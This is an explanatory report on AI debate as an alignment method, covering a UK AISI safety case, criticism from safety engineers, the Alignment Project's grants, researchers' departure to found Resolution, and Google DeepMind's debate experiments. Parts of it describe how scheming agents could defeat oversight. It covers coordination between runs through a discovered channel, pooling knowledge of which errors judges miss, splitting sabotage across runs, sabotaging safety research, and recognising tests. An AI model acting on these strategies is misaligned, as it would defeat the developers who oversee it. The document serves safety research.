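The OpenAI incident shows that a developer can be wrong about whether its agents are isolated, and that large numbers of agents may use a channel once they find one. It doesn't show that a properly sealed and reset datacentre, like the one in the sketch, would fail, because the OpenAI agents had found a working channel for messages and a way to reach outside systems. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues could treat coordination between runs as a hypothetical objection, but a developer writing a safety case now would need evidence against it.

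Scheming agents would also have a motive to pool what they learn about scoring. In the sketch, debates score everything the agent does, so the most useful thing for a scheming agent to know would be which mistakes the judges miss. Agents that shared what they had learned could find those mistakes much faster than one agent could alone.

Coordination between runs also undermines the way the sketch counts errors. Suppose sabotage takes ten bad actions and a developer can show that no run contains more than three. This rules out sabotage if the runs act separately, but five runs working together could manage it with two bad actions each. The developer would then have to limit total errors across all runs that might be in contact, which could be every run.

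The agent's papers leave the datacentre, so wiping it between runs doesn't prevent all influence from one run to the next. If developers give old papers to later runs as background reading, the agent can influence those runs through what it chose to include. Holland's result suggests that debates about accuracy wouldn't necessarily stop this. Buhl and colleagues suggested looking for suspicious correlations between papers over long periods. Given the Hugging Face incident, the outsiders who check that the company follows its rules should also try to break the isolation.

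### Would the AI sabotage research?

The sketch assumes the worst about every error, so it does not have to predict whether a model would sabotage research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) presents methods AISI has developed to investigate that question directly.

Evidence that a model doesn't sabotage safety research would considerably strengthen the fourth claim. The remaining errors would look more like ordinary mistakes scattered across many runs, and ten would seldom occur in the same run. But a model may behave well because it recognises a test, and Jang and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can sometimes recognise tests. Sabotage tests are most informative when a model fails them, since one clear case of sabotage would show that the danger is real.

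Research can also go wrong without sabotage. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI systems doing alignment research would make systematic errors that nobody detects. Training removes the errors that reviewers catch, so the remaining errors are disproportionately ones they miss. These errors may not resemble human mistakes, which would make experience with human researchers a poor guide. Some solutions may also depend on arguments that people can't evaluate.

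The paper's last reason is that AI systems with the same weights, data and training tend to make the same errors. Suppose five studies say that a safety method works, and each has a 90% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is about 0.9%. If they all rely on the same assumption, that chance could be as high as 10%, and anyone who treated the studies as independent would underestimate it by a factor of about ten. Even when the studies are correct, people can become overconfident by combining them badly.

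Debate doesn't yet solve this. The online forum version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that existing debate protocols may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence. A debate can establish that each study is sound and still leave the judge wrong about how much the studies prove together.

The low-stakes assumption has a serious problem, because people can use an agent's work in a high-stakes decision even if the agent's own setting is low-stakes. A single misleading paper may do little damage, as the sketch supposes. But at some point a company would use the agent's research to decide whether to train or release a more dangerous system, and a mistake then could be catastrophic.

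Buhl and colleagues' partial answer was that better oversight would help people evaluate whatever solutions AI systems propose. The 2026 paper also names scalable oversight as one of the two leading approaches to the problem, along with predicting how a model trained on easier tasks will behave on harder ones. But it adds that the developer must also judge the research as a whole, a requirement the sketch barely discusses.

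### Would a safety engineer accept it?

The safety case is unfinished, and Buhl and colleagues never presented it as complete. Feakins and colleagues describe what safety engineers normally expect. The team first lists the hazards, or possible sources of harm, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm from each would be. It removes each hazard if it can, and otherwise reduces the likelihood or severity of the harm. Some risk always remains, and a particular person or organisation, the risk owner, has to decide whether to accept it. The team keeps a log of all this from the start of development until the system goes out of use.

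The debate sketch lacks much of that. Its list of threats comes from reasoning about what could leave the datacentre, and it would rely on experts to confirm that the list is complete. It doesn't estimate the probability of a disaster, or say how much risk would be acceptable or who would accept it. The sketch mentions a failure of isolation as a possible objection, whereas a hazard log would name someone responsible for handling it and include a test and its results.

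Feakins and colleagues also object to an idea they find in other AISI work, that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems. They suggest the opposite may be true. In the debate sketch, for example, the adviser talks with staff every day and might persuade them to relax the rules. Safety therefore depends partly on whether employees feel able to refuse and whether managers support them, and better debate training wouldn't ensure either.

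Their broader complaint concerns the usual reason for using safety cases, which is their record in industries such as nuclear power. That record gives little reason to expect the same benefits if AI researchers take the name but leave out most of the method.

This criticism is fair, but it applies to AI safety cases in general, and some of it fits the debate sketch poorly. For example, Feakins and colleagues found that an earlier AISI template supported a claim directly with evidence, without arguing why the evidence was enough. The debate sketch's notation requires such an argument every time. Feakins and colleagues also include debate as one piece of evidence among many in their own example of a better safety case. The test results in that example are placeholders marked "X%", so following the traditional method more closely doesn't produce the missing evidence.

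Buhl and colleagues defend sketches as tools for research and coordination. They say that writing this one clarified their thinking and formed the basis for the alignment part of AISI's research agenda. They also stated its assumptions clearly enough for other researchers to test, and the work that followed supports their defence. Less than a year after they asked for experiments on exploration hacking, Jang and colleagues ran some and cited the sketch as one of their reasons. Guan and Hou attempted the kind of debate training it described, and Holland's team examined whether the honesty this training was meant to produce would be enough.

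This defence of the safety case holds only if everyone treats the document as a list of questions. It fails if a company fills in the document and takes the result as permission to proceed, which is the "paper safety" that engineers worry about. The list can also be incomplete. It omitted generalisation splitting, which Brown's team recognised only late in their experiments, after their other explanations had failed.

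## Did the two institutions follow through on debate?

Both institutions kept working on debate after 2025, but AISI lost the researchers who had led its effort. AISI published an alignment agenda with debate as the worked example and awarded £27 million in grants for alignment research. In mid-2026, several of its alignment researchers left to found a nonprofit. Google DeepMind continued to publish theory and used debate to train a Gemini model in a research experiment, which doesn't show that Google uses debate on the Gemini models it releases.

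### Problems for other fields

In May 2025, alongside the debate safety case, AISI set out an agenda for its alignment team. The team would take a proposed safety method, write out the safety case it would need, and look for gaps. It expected to restate many of the gaps as well-defined problems in established fields such as theoretical computer science. AISI would then fund specialists from outside AI safety to solve them.

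Prover-estimator debate, for example, works only for stable arguments, meaning those in which small errors don't change the conclusion. In some theoretical settings, computer scientists know how to turn an unstable calculation into a stable one. An open question in the agenda is whether anyone can do the same for arguments in ordinary language. A mathematician could work on this question without knowing how to train a debater or what an AI company would do with the result.

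The list also included work for other specialists. Cognitive scientists could design and test ways for people to give verdicts on subclaims. Machine-learning researchers could check whether obfuscated arguments turn up in debates between AIs, as the theory predicts. One problem was about arguments with a single fragile step, such as the initial restatement of a question, where an error ruins everything that follows. The team suspected that accidental errors at such a step do less harm than deliberate ones, and wanted someone to make this precise. The team estimated that the known problems could occupy ten times as many theorists as were then working on alignment.

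AISI's plan could be useful even if debate failed. One reader commented online that he didn't expect debate to work but was glad it led to problems worth solving anyway. A member of the team agreed that some of the results should be useful without debate. So it would be unfair to judge AISI only by whether debate now works.

Researchers have since worked on several items on the list, including exploration hacking and training with the prover-estimator rules, but not on how often important arguments are stable.

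### The Alignment Project

AISI needed much more money to recruit whole fields. In early 2025 its Challenge Fund offered academics and nonprofits up to £200,000 each, according to UK AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which started with just over £15 million and offered up to £1 million per project. The first partners included Canada's AI safety institute, the AI company Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the charity Schmidt Sciences.

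The new fund was worth about $20 million, a lot of money for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of technical alignment and oversight projects, had given them about $12 million in the previous year.

The fund covered AI control as well as alignment, and grouped its research questions by discipline. In its launch post, UK AISI said that many of the alignment questions were about scalable oversight and debate because its teams and collaborators had worked most on those areas, and that readers shouldn't take the extra detail as a sign of greater importance. It planned to develop the other areas to the same level.

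By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. New partners included OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian government department that runs the country's AI safety institute. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how UK AISI chose the first grants. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 received grants.

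OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), a fifth of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the money would pay for more of the projects that reviewers had already approved and would not influence the selection. It also says that one reason to pay outsiders is that today's main safety methods may not keep working as AI advances, and the field would then need ideas developed separately from those of the large companies.

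The Alignment Project grew out of AISI's debate work. Its listed backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, but not Google, the company with the most explicit commitment to debate. Its absence from the list is weak evidence about Google's own spending on safety.

### How many grants are about debate?

AISI's announcement doesn't sort the 60 grants by method, so it gives no total for debate or scalable oversight. It describes three grants, and the ELLIS Institute, a research centre in Tübingen, Germany, has described a fourth. None is strictly a debate project, but all four are relevant to gaps in the debate safety case. The links in this table's last column are inferences, not the grant holders' own descriptions.

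| Grant holders | What they are studying | Related gap in the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio | An AI in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them | Getting honest answers from a system that people can't check |
| The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, with colleagues | Rules and incentives for AI systems, including what to let them remember | Designing games that reward honesty, and preventing coordination between runs |
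| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford | A training method with more predictable results | Knowing whether training has reached good play |
| The ELLIS Institute | Whether models can tell when someone is testing them | Trusting tests for sabotage |

Counting only grants with "debate" in the title would therefore understate how much of the fund's work could help debate, but counting every related grant could overstate it, since almost any research on AI incentives has some connection to debate. The four examples show that the fund was much broader than the 2025 safety case. LawZero's project, for example, belongs to a separate research programme that AISI's agenda had named as another route to honest AI.

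The first results are appearing. Bergemann and Morris have written a paper with Andrew Koh, *Mechanism design for alignment and control* (2026), on the subject of their grant. Holland and colleagues cite it in their study of how a debater can mislead with true statements. The Australian department that backs the Alignment Project funded that study, but the acknowledgements credit the department without mentioning the Alignment Project.

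Theorists from outside the field also appear to be joining in, as AISI had hoped. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, computer scientists at American universities, joined the prover-estimator paper for its 2026 correction. They then worked with Google DeepMind's Jonah Brown-Cohen on the protocol for stable arguments that Li and colleagues published in October. The agenda called for this kind of work, but that doesn't prove that AISI's money or agenda brought them in.

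AISI didn't keep to its plan for a second round. In February 2026 it said that applications would open that summer, and in March the Alignment Project's *Our priority research areas* gave the same date. By August the Alignment Project's website said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. Several people behind the programme had left in the meantime, which may partly explain the change.

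### The debate researchers leave AISI

Geoffrey Irving announced in May 2026 that he was leaving AISI. In *Reflections on AISI*, he says he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would continue to advise the institute. He also says that by the end he spent only about 20% of his time on alignment and the rest advising AISI's other research teams and the government, almost the reverse of when he started.

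In June, Irving and others launched a nonprofit called Sequent, soon renamed Resolution. Its founders include Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts from AISI's alignment team, and four people from Timaeus, a research group that uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how AI models learn. More researchers from the alignment team joined them. At least two of the debate safety case's four authors, Irving and Pfau, therefore left AISI about a year after publishing it.

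In July, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Of this, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs. The guaranteed part is about three times the size of the Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation and was the only funder at the start.

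Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff by mid-2028. It wants theoretical reasons to expect that an AI that behaves well in training will also behave well in situations developers can't control. Its founders think companies mostly react to problems as they appear, and that this approach could fail with AI much more capable than people. They made Resolution independent partly so they could speak out if they found only obstacles.

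### One bet among several

Debate has a smaller place at Resolution than it had in AISI's 2025 agenda. The launch post lists five research areas that interest the founders. One is scalable oversight, where debate is one of three approaches, along with LawZero's Scientist AI and amplification, in which people use AI assistance to answer questions they couldn't answer alone. The remaining areas include learning theory, game theory and the study of how a model's personality traits vary together.

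The founders connect these areas to debate's weaknesses. They write that debate would be "useless" if its equilibria were safe but ordinary training could not reach them. Learning theory might predict which equilibria training does reach, and debate could then help supply accurate rewards during training. The 2025 safety case also included this gap, but as one missing piece in an argument about debate. Resolution treats it as a separate research field that could succeed even if debate doesn't.

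Irving has never presented the portfolio as a set of safe bets. In his farewell post he wrote that "we don't have any single bet that is all that likely to work". Asked on the 80,000 Hours podcast later in 2026 which technique he expected to succeed, he named a combination of scalable oversight, learning theory and work on models' personalities, without singling out debate.

More than a year after the prover-estimator protocol appeared, Irving said there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments. He added that no current method of scalable oversight is certain to work for superhuman AI, even in a simplified mathematical model.

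He also said that current models lose accuracy after a few turns, whereas people can argue for hours and exchange dozens or hundreds of points. His claim about models is an informal judgement, but it fits the studies in which extra rounds rarely helped.

The largest change is the plan to have AI do more of the research. AISI's agenda relied on recruiting specialists from other fields. Resolution still wants senior researchers, but Irving described it as "pivoting more to the machines". He expects AI to be more useful for theory than for experiments, because software can check whether a proof is correct and researchers can train models on the result.

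That doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving. The founders say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and they aren't confident that automated research will succeed in time. The strategy also faces the problem debate was invented to solve, because people will have to judge research done by AI systems that may soon understand it better than they do. Proofs help only with the parts of that research that mathematicians can state exactly.

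### What AISI still does on alignment

In October 2026, UK AISI's home page still listed alignment as part of its technical research. The page divided that research into following the development of AI, evaluating risks to national security and public safety, and advancing solutions. Alignment appeared in the last group, with AI control and safeguards against misuse. The featured work included two pieces on topics other than alignment, a comparison of how well open and closed models can carry out cyberattacks and a study of how chatbots persuade people.

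In 2025 AISI described safeguards, control and alignment as three separate efforts and was hiring for all of them. It expected control to stop working reliably once AI became too capable for human auditors, and gave this as a reason to invest in alignment. It named debate as one existing method it wanted to improve. The 2026 home page doesn't mention debate, but it is much shorter, so the omission doesn't mean that AISI dropped the subject.

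Other evidence suggests that AISI's alignment research continues in a more experimental form. A 2026 AISI case study by Souly, Kirk and colleagues tests whether models sabotage safety research. Irving also mentioned a paper by AISI's David Africa on how training models to behave consistently can make their written reasoning harder to follow. Such work suits AISI, a government institute that mainly tests models and has early access to new ones.

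It is much less clear who at AISI would carry on the theoretical work on debate. In August, the Alignment Project's website still offered grant holders help from AISI's alignment team, but that text may have been written before the departures. Resolution's launch post doesn't say how many of the team left. Irving said that in the years ahead AISI should test for dangerous abilities, strengthen companies' defences and advise on policy, but he didn't mention proving theorems about debate.

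### Google DeepMind's record since April 2025

Debate research has lasted longer at Google DeepMind, though it was easy to miss at first. In December 2025, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* listed amplified oversight among the company's safety teams and gave the April 2025 plan as its public alignment agenda. But none of the 14 publications listed for the company that year was mainly about debate. Some were about interpretability or monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

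Each entry in the review received only about two hours of work, and the announcement of prover-estimator debate appears under a different heading. Google DeepMind had also tested a simple form of debate in its fact-checking research. Still, the list is a reminder that a plan to work "most heavily on debate" within one area of research doesn't make debate a large share of all the company's safety work.

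Theoretical work on debate sped up in 2026. Brown-Cohen, who has been an author of Google DeepMind's main theoretical papers on debate since 2023, co-wrote February's paper on how little of a debate the judge needs to read and October's paper on a protocol for stable arguments. Irving told 80,000 Hours that AI companies do hardly any theory, which is a little unfair to Google DeepMind. But Brown-Cohen was the company's only author on the October paper, so its theoretical work may depend heavily on him.

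The strongest evidence of follow-through is the August 2026 debate-training experiment by Kenton and colleagues. The paper's eleven authors include Rohin Shah, who was also lead author on Google DeepMind's safety plan. They updated all the parameters of a large model, which takes far more computing power than only asking existing models to argue. When they instructed the model to misbehave, training still made it more accurate, and debate did better than the baseline.

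The team's 2024 plan was to make AI judges behave more like people and then train the debaters. The August experiment covers only the second half. The researchers never updated the judge. They chose a weaker one to imitate a future in which each generation of AI supervises the next, so the experiment doesn't show how debate training would work with a judge that thinks like a person.

### An agreement that doesn't mention debate

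AISI and Google DeepMind signed a research agreement in December 2025. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) lists three subjects for it: monitoring a model's written reasoning, the social and emotional effects of AI, and AI's effects on the economy. Debate is not listed, though it would have been an obvious subject, since researchers from both institutions had already written the prover-estimator paper together. Google DeepMind also agreed to share models, data and ideas that it doesn't make public.

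UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists only the first and last of these subjects. It calls them initial areas, so the two sides could add debate later. Researchers also didn't need a formal agreement to work on debate. Irving, then still at AISI, and Brown-Cohen published their paper on the judge's reading time two months after the signing. They had begun collaborating before the agreement, and their work together seems to have relied more on personal ties than on institutional plans.

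The agreement raises a question about AISI's independence, because AISI also tests Google DeepMind's models. Fortune (2025) asked William Isaac, the company's director of responsibility, whether the partnership might affect those tests. He didn't answer directly, but said that the research was separate from the two organisations' other dealings and concerned future questions, not current models. He added that no money would change hands and that the researchers would publish their results. Publication would help outsiders check the joint research, but not the tests.

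### Does Google use debate on Gemini?

There is good evidence that Google DeepMind has trained a Gemini-class model with debate in an experiment, but this is not evidence that it uses debate to make its products. The experiment covered only mathematics and used an older class of model than Gemini 3, which had been out since 2025. Kenton and colleagues present their results as a sign that debate training is feasible.

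Debate also took longer to reach its best accuracy, for two reasons. The researchers had to cut the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, to a quarter of its usual value to keep training stable. Also, only half of each batch of examples trained the model to solve problems, because the other half trained the critic. A company might still accept slower training for tasks without an answer key.

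None of this shows that Google doesn't use debate. AI companies keep many details of their training secret, and even this paper relies on a private training algorithm and a private set of problems. Isaac and Larter's brief account of how the company checks its models mentions outside testers and an internal safety council but not debate, which a short announcement could leave out. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* noted a lack of publicly documented production use of scalable oversight protocols, but a company could be using one privately.

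Related methods are probably already in use. Irving believes AI companies train models partly on other models' critiques of their work, though he said he didn't know this for certain. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 project by Shao and colleagues that used a method similar to debate to train mathematics models on a large scale. In it, one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. The project aimed to make the models better at mathematics. A company could adopt much of the debate method for the same reason, without the exploration guarantees or the checks on human judgement that AISI's safety case requires.
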